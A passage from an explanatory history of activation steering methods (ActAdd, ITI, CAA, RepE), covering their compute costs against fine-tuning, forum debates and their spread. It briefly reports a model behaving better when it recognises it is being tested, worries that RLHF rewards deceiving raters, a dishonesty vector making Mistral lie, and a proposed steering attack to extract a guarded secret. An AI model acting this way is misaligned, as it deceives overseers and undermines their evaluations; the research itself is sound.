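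These figures leave out the search for good settings, which can take much more compute than creating the vector. To find the best layer for the wedding vector, Turner's group generated 200 completions of 40 tokens at each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, or 384,000 tokens. Computing the vector itself required only two prompts, with about four tokens in total. For CAA, testing 32 layers with two multipliers on 50 questions takes 3,200 runs per behaviour, while computing the vector takes at most 2,000.

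Later vectors for the same model can take less work. Turner and colleagues found they could usually reuse a layer and coefficient for properties at a similar level of abstraction. The love vector worked best at layer 6, and a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. Even so, they acknowledged that searching for these settings made ActAdd less convenient than writing a prompt.

### Why ITI can run at no extra cost

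The following steps turn ITI's shift into a permanent edit of the model.

1. Multiply out ITI's formula for what the heads in layer ℓ add to the residual stream: a′(ℓ) = Σᵢ Qᵢ (zᵢ + α σᵢ θᵢ) = Σᵢ Qᵢ zᵢ + α Σᵢ σᵢ Qᵢ θᵢ.
2. The first sum is the heads' ordinary contribution, which depends on the text.
3. Nothing in the second sum depends on the text. The researcher has chosen α, the training data determine σᵢ and θᵢ, and Qᵢ is part of the model's weights. The sum is therefore one constant vector, b(ℓ).
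4. Many transformers already add a constant vector, called a bias, at this point. Replace the old bias b₀(ℓ) with b₀(ℓ) + b(ℓ).

The edited model performs the same operations as before, with different bias values. The number of operations is the same whether ITI shifts 48 heads or all 1,024, because the shifts add up to one vector per layer. LLaMA has no bias at this point in the layer, so the user must add one. This requires 4,096 additions per token in each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total, while the rest of the forward pass takes roughly 14 billion operations.

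In his post on CAA, Alex Turner claims zero overhead for the same reason. The claim doesn't quite fit the published method, which adds the vector only after the user's prompt, because a bias would also act on the prompt itself. A bias also can't reproduce ActAdd, which changes only the first few positions, or RepE's contrast vector, which differs for each input. Storing the vector in the weights also makes it harder to switch steering on and off for each request.

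Turner points out that fine-tuning could change the same bias by gradient descent. In that case, the two methods would produce models that take the same compute to run, and any saving would come from how the researcher finds the vector.

### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens in all. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes

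2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 50,000 = 7 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Full fine-tuning also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. The total is about 6 operations per parameter per token. Going through the same text three times, or for three epochs, takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 150,000 = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations.

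The fine-tuning takes nine times as many operations as the forward passes, but both amounts are small. A GPU that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the forward passes in 7 seconds and the fine-tuning in about a minute.

The ratio also depends on the training schedule. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned for only one epoch, and CAA runs every question twice, once with each answer letter. In this setup, fine-tuning takes 6 operations for every 4 in CAA, so CAA has only a modest advantage in arithmetic.

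The difference in memory matters more, because a model that doesn't fit on the available GPUs won't run without workarounds. In half precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take about 14 GB. Full training with Adam, the standard optimiser, needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each step. That comes to 112 GB, plus the activations that training has to store.

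Published figures are similar or somewhat lower. The 2025 survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* gives 80 to 120 GB for full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B. A researcher with a 24 GB consumer GPU could therefore steer the model in half precision, but full fine-tuning with Adam might not fit even on an 80 GB data-centre GPU.

### Cheaper fine-tuning arrived at the same time

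Few people had to pay for full fine-tuning, however. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues had introduced in 2021, freezes the model and trains only small added matrices. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

y = xW + s x L₁L₂

Here s is a fixed scale, and only L₁ and L₂ change during training. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, L₁ is 4,096 × 8 and L₂ is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold about 65,500. The optimiser needs gradients and running averages only for those.

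In May 2023, the month of the GPT-2-XL post, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced memory use further in *QLoRA* by compressing the frozen weights to about 4 bits each. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation and passes gradients through them to the adapters. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on a single GPU. Training a chatbot this way took 24 hours. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed weights took up about 5 GB and the adapters 26 MB.

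Two other papers give measurements for models of this size. *ModuLoRA* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one short text at a time, and *AQLoRA* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under different settings. Their figures for LoRA differ mainly because the first kept the frozen weights in full precision. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

| Use of a 7-billion-parameter model | GPU memory | Basis |
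|---|---|---|
| Forward passes, half precision | 14 GB | Estimate, weights only |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 112 GB | Estimate, without activations |
| LoRA, full precision | 38.4 GB | *ModuLoRA* |
| LoRA, half precision | 19.1 GiB | *AQLoRA* |
| QLoRA | 5.2 GB | *ModuLoRA* |
| QLoRA | 10.0 GiB | *AQLoRA* |

By the summer of 2023, a researcher could fine-tune a compressed model in less memory than steering the same model in half precision required. Steering can use compressed weights too, so it still needed less memory, but the gap was smaller than the eightfold difference between 14 GB and 112 GB. Fine-tuning still required training examples and a choice of learning rate, while ActAdd required two prompts.

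Prompting needs even less setup, since it takes only a written instruction, but the model has to process that instruction on every request. A 50-token instruction adds about 7 × 10¹¹ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model, so after 1,000 requests it has used as much computation as the forward passes in the estimate above. Software can avoid most of this by storing the activations for an instruction that never changes. Turner and colleagues also note that a steering vector takes up no space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This matters when the prompt would otherwise contain a long set of worked examples, but hardly at all when it would be a single sentence.

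Finding a good prompt also takes time, and people can't adjust a prompt as smoothly as a steering coefficient. But worked examples in the prompt beat ITI on TruthfulQA when both used the same 5% of the questions.

### The argument over equal data

ITI scored higher than fine-tuning on the same test. Training all of LLaMA-7B's weights on those questions raised its share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 36.1%, compared with 43.5% for ITI. Fine-tuning nearly matched ITI on truth alone, at 47.1% to ITI's 49.1%, but the fine-tuned model gave more uninformative answers. Fine-tuning also slightly improved the model's prediction of ordinary text, because the researchers mixed web pages into the training, whereas ITI made prediction worse.

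Commenters on the Alignment Forum disputed whether steering generally gets more out of the same data than fine-tuning does. The dispute began under Panickssery's August 2023 post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Turner was excited that steering had reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked how Turner knew that fine-tuning couldn't do the same, since Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy.

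The post on CAA directly compared steering with fine-tuning. The researchers used the same question pairs to compute a sycophancy vector and to fine-tune layer 15 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the layer where they added the vector. The fine-tuned models chose the type of answer they were trained to give on over 95% of new multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of free-text answers that another model, Claude 2, judged sycophantic.

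| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector increased sycophancy by 14 percentage points, and fine-tuning increased it by 4.5. Turner concluded that steering works better than fine-tuning on the same amount of data. He argued that during fine-tuning, the model learns little more from a question once it gives the trained letter nearly all the probability. CAA compares the model's internal states after each letter, and these can still differ.

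A commenter replied that the original question had been about reducing sycophancy, where fine-tuning reached 2% and steering 1%. Both were so close to zero that the test couldn't show which was better or whether their benefits add up. Turner agreed that Greenblatt had been talking only about reduction, and edited the post so it no longer singled him out. Turner said he had predicted that the benefits would add up, and offered to run a harder test.

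Greenblatt also objected that training a model to pick answer letters is an unnatural way to change its free text. Another commenter suggested that some of the gain might disappear if training gave more weight to answers to which the model had initially assigned low probability. In the comparison with prompting, worked examples meant to reduce sycophancy seemed to increase it in the 13-billion-parameter model, and one of the CAA researchers agreed that nobody had optimised them. The final version of the paper uses explicit instructions in the system prompt instead.

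Greenblatt did change his mind on one point, accepting that steering could learn more from a small dataset than LoRA in at least some cases. Sheng Liu and colleagues had compared their in-context vectors with LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, and the vectors reduced toxic text more with the same number of examples.

The published CAA paper extends the test to seven behaviours, with less favourable results for steering. GPT-4 rated free-text answers when each method was used alone to increase or decrease each behaviour, which gives 14 comparisons. Fine-tuning shifted the rating further in the intended direction in nine of them. For example, it raised the corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 6.49, while the vector raised it to 4.70. Neither method was at its best, because the fine-tuning settings had not been optimised and the vectors were applied with a multiplier of only 1.

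Later tests were also mixed. Wu, Arora and colleagues ranked steering behind both prompting and fine-tuning in AxBench. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 that raised its TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and needed little data. After an update to Gemini, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. Turner had written in the CAA post that he expected activation addition to work equally well on frontier models, but later added a note saying he had been wrong.

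Wu, Yu and colleagues report in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that trained steering vectors can be competitive with prompting. But training requires the backward passes that the 2023 methods had avoided.

### Discovery and spread

Steering's low compute requirements don't explain why the discoveries came in 2023. Two forward passes through GPT-2-XL took just as little compute relative to fine-tuning in 2019, and the cost of fine-tuning was falling when the steering papers appeared. A lack of computing power didn't force the groups into steering either. The ITI and CAA researchers both fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models for comparison, and the RepE group trained low-rank adapters as part of its own method.

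The small amount of compute each experiment needed probably helped Turner's group in a more limited way, as did the group's software, by making it quick to try prompt pairs that seemed unlikely to work.

Steering's low compute and data requirements explain its spread among researchers much better than they explain its practical use. Someone with one GPU and no labelled data could repeat the basic result in an afternoon, then try another concept, layer or model without a new training run. But anyone who only wanted a model to behave differently could write a prompt, which was easier and often worked better.

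## How alignment researchers and others spread the methods

Steering experiments were easy to repeat, and many people heard about them from alignment researchers. These researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and often worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They developed several of the 2023 methods and publicised them on their own forums. Academic groups with other interests developed similar methods and published them at conferences, so their work can help show how much the spread depended on the alignment community.

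### Who did the work

ActAdd, CAA and RepE came largely from people whose main concern was AI safety. The GPT-2-XL project had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version of the paper by Turner and colleagues lists two of its seven authors as independent researchers. It lists Ulisse Mini at MATS, a training programme for alignment research, and Lisa Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. The other three worked at Anthropic, Arb Research and the University of Bristol. Some of the seven may have had different jobs in the spring of 2023. The acknowledgements are better evidence of the group's ties to alignment researchers, since the group thanks Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and other well-known figures in the field there for comments on an earlier draft.

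MATS, then called SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months. Panickssery took part in the summer of 2023. Between 21 July and 26 August she wrote five forum posts on topics such as sycophancy and the internal activations of Llama 2, and this work grew into CAA. Steering suited a short programme because a newcomer could get results within days.

The RepE paper has 21 authors, 11 of whom list the Center for AI Safety as an affiliation, some alongside a university. The paper also includes an appendix on how the work might affect the long-term risks of advanced AI.

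ITI is harder to classify. All five authors worked at Harvard, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded them. But they thank several people who worked on alignment, including Collin Burns and Owain Evans. They also say they aim to elicit "latent knowledge" from a model's activations. Alignment researchers had used that phrase since 2021 for the problem of getting a model to output the information it has stored.

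The other groups worked in academic natural language processing and interpretability. Subramani and Peters were at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and the REMEDI group was at MIT. The function-vector group was at Northeastern, and the task-vector group was at Tel Aviv University and Google. These groups mostly wanted to know what a model stores and how it learns from examples.

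### What alignment researchers hoped to gain

Steering appealed to alignment researchers partly because it could control models without relying on human feedback. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. *Inference-Time Intervention* argues that this requires a lot of labelling and computation, and that a model trained to please its raters might do best by deceiving them. For example, if raters can't tell that a convincing answer is false, training rewards it as much as a true one. Steering changes activations associated with truth, so it doesn't have to reward text for looking true.

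Turner's group made a related argument in the GPT-2-XL post, that a model fine-tuned to sound nice might simply memorise nice things to say in the situations the training covers. The group hoped that a steering vector could instead strengthen goals the model already had. Turner was openly unsure about this, and said in the comments that the method might change only the style of the text, or might let people switch a model's priorities on and off. Even in the best case, the group didn't expect the method to replace RLHF entirely.

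The post describes an experiment, suggested by Tristan Hume, that would test the more ambitious hope:

1. Tell a capable model a secret and instruct it to reveal the secret only to someone who gives a password.
2. Check that ordinary questioning doesn't get the secret out.
3. Find a vector for being unable to keep secrets.
4. Add the vector and see whether the model gives the secret away in many different situations.

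Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months. Success would be better evidence of control over a model's behaviour than a change of topic or tone, because the model would have to act against its instructions.

The 2023 methods reduced the need for human judgement but did not remove it. ITI and CAA both need labelled answers, and many of the most striking demonstrations used chat models that had already been trained with human feedback (RLHF).

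The methods also appealed to alignment researchers because they offered access to information that a model encodes but doesn't output. *Inference-Time Intervention* cites earlier evidence of a "generation-discrimination gap", meaning that a model can be better at judging answers than at writing them. A future model might represent its plan as dangerous without mentioning the danger, and a supervisor who could read the model's activations wouldn't have to rely on its output. Zou and colleagues' lie detector was an early attempt at this kind of supervision, but its false alarms made it far from dependable.

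Some of the early enthusiasm soon faded. Thomas Kwa, who had praised the GPT-2-XL post highly, wrote that it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by around 1%. Twelve days after the post appeared, he added that he now found RLHF more impressive, although he still thought editing activations had opened more promising directions. In February 2024, a forum user was still asking how activation vectors were supposed to reduce the risks from AI.

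### What the forum record shows

That question appears on LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page, which collects posts that users have tagged with the topic. By April 2025 it listed 42 posts, including these:

| Date | Subject of the post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2023 | Maze-solving network | 328 | 27 |
| 13 May 2023 | GPT-2-XL | 436 | 97 |
| 11 June 2023 | ITI | 195 | 4 |
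| 28 July 2023 | Reducing sycophancy | 122 | 17 |
| 6 September 2023 | ActAdd preprint | 105 | 3 |
| 2 January 2024 | CAA | 123 | 29 |

Points are a rough measure of approval. They come from votes, and votes from established members count for more, so 436 points doesn't mean 436 readers. Points also don't show how many people read a post without voting or tried the method themselves.

There is some direct evidence that readers acted on the GPT-2-XL post. Within nine days, Garrett Baker had posted two sets of experiments with activation additions in small networks. Another reader added a version of the method to a tool for studying agents in simple grid worlds. The post's public notebooks probably helped them.

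The post also reached people in industry and universities. One commenter said that a reading group at DeepMind had just discussed it and that people there were confused about why it wasn't on arXiv. DeepMind researchers were therefore discussing the method before the August preprint, although it is unclear from one comment whether any of them used it. A member of Victor Veitch's lab at the University of Chicago pointed out in the comments that the lab had done similar vector arithmetic in image generators.

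Kenneth Li posted a summary of ITI on the forum five days after the preprint came out, and thanked someone called Bogdan for the suggestion. The forum gave the work more readers among alignment researchers but can't have helped to produce it, because it was already finished.

One line of work moved from the forum into the academic literature. In August 2023, Ole Jorgensen posted an analysis of why subtracting a second prompt improves activation additions. That December, he and his colleagues published their paper on mean-centring. By May 2024, *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) had included mean-centring in its review of activation engineering, alongside latent steering vectors, ITI and ActAdd. It attributes the "growing interest" in these methods to a desire to control models and improve their performance on particular tasks, which is a more ordinary motive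 than preventing a catastrophe.

Of the forum's 42 tagged posts, one dates from 2022, 21 from 2023 and 20 from 2024. Seventeen of the 2023 posts came before the RepE preprint in October, so RepE can't have started the interest there. The record is incomplete because users choose which posts to tag, and the list contains nothing after September 2024.

### Blog posts and hobbyist software

RepE reached a more general audience in January 2024, when Scott Alexander explained the honesty vector in *The Road To Honest AI*, a post on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten. He illustrated it with an imaginary network in which certain circles turn green whenever the model lies, so that changing their colour changes how honest the model is. He credited the method to Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety and their academic co-authors, and didn't mention ActAdd or ITI.

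Alexander's essay overstated how certain the results were. He wrote that models that seem to hallucinate are in fact lying, because the internal pattern for honesty weakens. But Zou and colleagues' detector gave false alarms, so a low honesty score doesn't prove that a model is lying. He also described adding the vector to the model's weights, but RepE's basic method adds it to the activations. He was more careful about power-seeking, and asked whether the vector made a model seek power or only talk about doing so.

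Soon afterwards, the programmer Theia Vogel made the method easy for hobbyists to use. The post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* on vgel.me introduced repeng, a small software library for making what Vogel called "control vectors". Each control vector is a set of steering vectors, one for each layer. The post credits the RepE paper, mentions Alexander's essay, and briefly refers to the earlier work on GPT-2-XL.

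To make an honesty vector, Vogel took about 300 simple facts from the RepE group's data and cut each one off at many points. The rest of the procedure followed RepE, using contrasting instructions and PCA. The process took just over a minute for Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

Vogel then asked the model what it would tell its boss after arriving late because of a party. With the honesty vector subtracted at a strength of 2, the model replied that it would claim the sky was green. At 1.5, it gave a believable lie, that the party had been a work event.

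Vogel remarked that the RepE paper had left a lot unexplored "outside of the safety stuff". Vogel's post includes vectors for laziness, creativity, political views and being high on psychedelic drugs. The drug vector made the model's text break down into long strings of the letter "o". Subtracting the laziness vector might make a coding assistant work harder. People could now enjoy steering, or find it useful, without caring about alignment.

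In March 2024, Vogel also added support for control vectors to llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers. Users could then apply a vector somebody else had made without writing Python code. By that summer, llama.cpp included a tool for making new vectors.

These hobbyists had mostly learned about steering from RepE, even though the GPT-2-XL post was earlier and had public code. But RepE worked on recent chat models, which were far more fun to steer than GPT-2-XL.

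### How quickly the number of papers grew

The best figures on research come from a survey by Wehner and colleagues, who in early 2025 counted more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the previous year. Roughly 30 were older, so even if all of those had appeared the year before that, the annual number would have more than tripled.

Research on language models in general was also growing fast, so some of this increase would have happened even if steering had become no more popular. The relevant comparison is

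growth in steering's share = growth in steering papers ÷ growth in all language-model papers.

Steering papers grew by a factor of about 3.3. If the total number of language-model papers doubled in the same year, steering's share of them grew by a factor of about 1.7. The total would have had to more than triple to explain the whole increase, so steering papers probably made up a larger share than before. But the doubling is only an assumption, and almost any new topic grows quickly when it starts from a few papers.

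The survey's search method could also exaggerate the influence of the best-known groups. Wehner and colleagues started from the RepE, ActAdd and ITI papers and looked for later work that cited them. They also searched for terms such as "activation steering" and followed the references in relevant papers. This search could easily miss a group that reached a similar method without citing those papers or using those terms. It was thorough only up to the end of August 2024, so the figures for later months are probably too low.

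Of the 87 papers published by that date, they counted 58, or two-thirds, with only academic authors, 19 from universities and companies working together, and 8 from companies alone. Most of the research was therefore happening in universities within about 15 months of the GPT-2-XL post, while the number of tagged posts on LessWrong barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

Researchers with academic jobs can also belong to the alignment community, however. Wehner, who worked at a German research centre, had posted an introduction to representation engineering on LessWrong in July 2024, before the survey came out. David Krueger, one of his co-authors, is a professor known for his work on AI safety. Counting employers therefore can't distinguish researchers who wanted safer models from those who had found a promising topic.

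The choice of models also fits the open-weight explanation. Of the ten most popular models in these papers, eight were Meta's Llama models or derived from them, and nine had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Most of the researchers worked with models they could download and run on modest hardware.

Sixty of the 87 papers tried to improve the methods, 22 mainly applied them to a problem, and only 3 set out to evaluate them. By this measure, steering had spread mainly as a research topic, and researchers had done far less work on whether it was reliable enough to use.

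A second survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, appeared at about the same time. It calls the field an "emerging discipline". Its authors worked at several universities and at companies including Amazon Web Services, Perplexity and Wisent AI. Each survey describes itself as the first of its kind.

### Adoption by AI developers

Wehner and colleagues found only one group that had tried these methods on a leading proprietary model by August 2024. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split activations into many separate features, to find directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. For about a day, the company let the public talk to a version of the model with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

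Personal connections probably helped steering reach the companies. Monte MacDiarmid, who wrote most of the main library code for the GPT-2-XL work, co-authored the Anthropic study. Panickssery also went to work at Anthropic, and Turner joined Google DeepMind, where he tried steering on Gemini. But Anthropic already had a large interpretability team and might well have tried steering without these connections.

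In August 2025, Anthropic published research on persona vectors, which represent character traits such as evil, sycophancy, and a tendency to hallucinate. The method is similar to CAA. The researchers prompted a model both to show a trait and to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. They used the resulting vectors to monitor changes in a model's character and to find training data likely to cause them.

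They also used steering during training, which the groups of 2023 had not done. If some training data would make a model more sycophantic, the researchers added the sycophancy vector while the model trained on that data. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights. When they then removed the vector, the model was less sycophantic than it would have been after ordinary training. These experiments used open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that Anthropic was steering the versions of Claude it sold.

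Anthropic used steering to test a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to this recognition and found that the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Steering doesn't have to work as well for testing as for everyday use, because a vector that slightly damages the text can still show what a model might do in other circumstances.

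By 2026, steering was an established research topic. Braun describes steering vectors as especially prominent within activation engineering. Researchers were still proposing refinements, such as *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026). That paper cites 2025 work by Alessandro Stolfo, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, who used steering to make models follow instructions better, a goal any software company might share.

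### Groups outside the alignment community

The discoveries did not depend on alignment researchers. Subramani and colleagues published their vectors a year before the GPT-2-XL post, and REMEDI also came before it. Function vectors and task vectors came out of research on in-context learning. Wehner and colleagues' survey includes another example from 2023, a paper on making language models less toxic. In it, Chak Tou Leong and colleagues compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to be toxic, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. Their method is close to ActAdd's subtraction, although they were working on an ordinary problem in language processing.

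The alignment community's effect on the spread is harder to judge. The closest thing to a comparison is between the 2022 paper on latent steering vectors, which appeared at an academic conference, and the GPT-2-XL post, which appeared on an alignment forum. The paper led to no burst of steering papers in the following year, while readers of the post were running their own experiments within days. But the comparison can't isolate the forum's effect, because the methods and timing also differed. The 2022 method needed a separate search for each sentence, while the post's took minutes. ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime and made far more people interested in language models.

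The paper on function vectors, a similar idea, appeared at a major machine-learning conference, and other researchers have since tested its claims in many models and languages. This is evidence that by late 2023, a good paper on vectors inside language models could reach readers through academic channels without being promoted on a forum. Alignment researchers probably made steering popular sooner than it would otherwise have been, and directed much of the early work towards honesty, sycophancy and refusal. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that the methods would have stayed obscure without them.

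The two communities have since become hard to tell apart. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They include steering among the possible safety applications. Their co-authors include Belinda Li, who helped develop REMEDI and now lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations, and Mor Geva, who co-wrote the task-vector paper.
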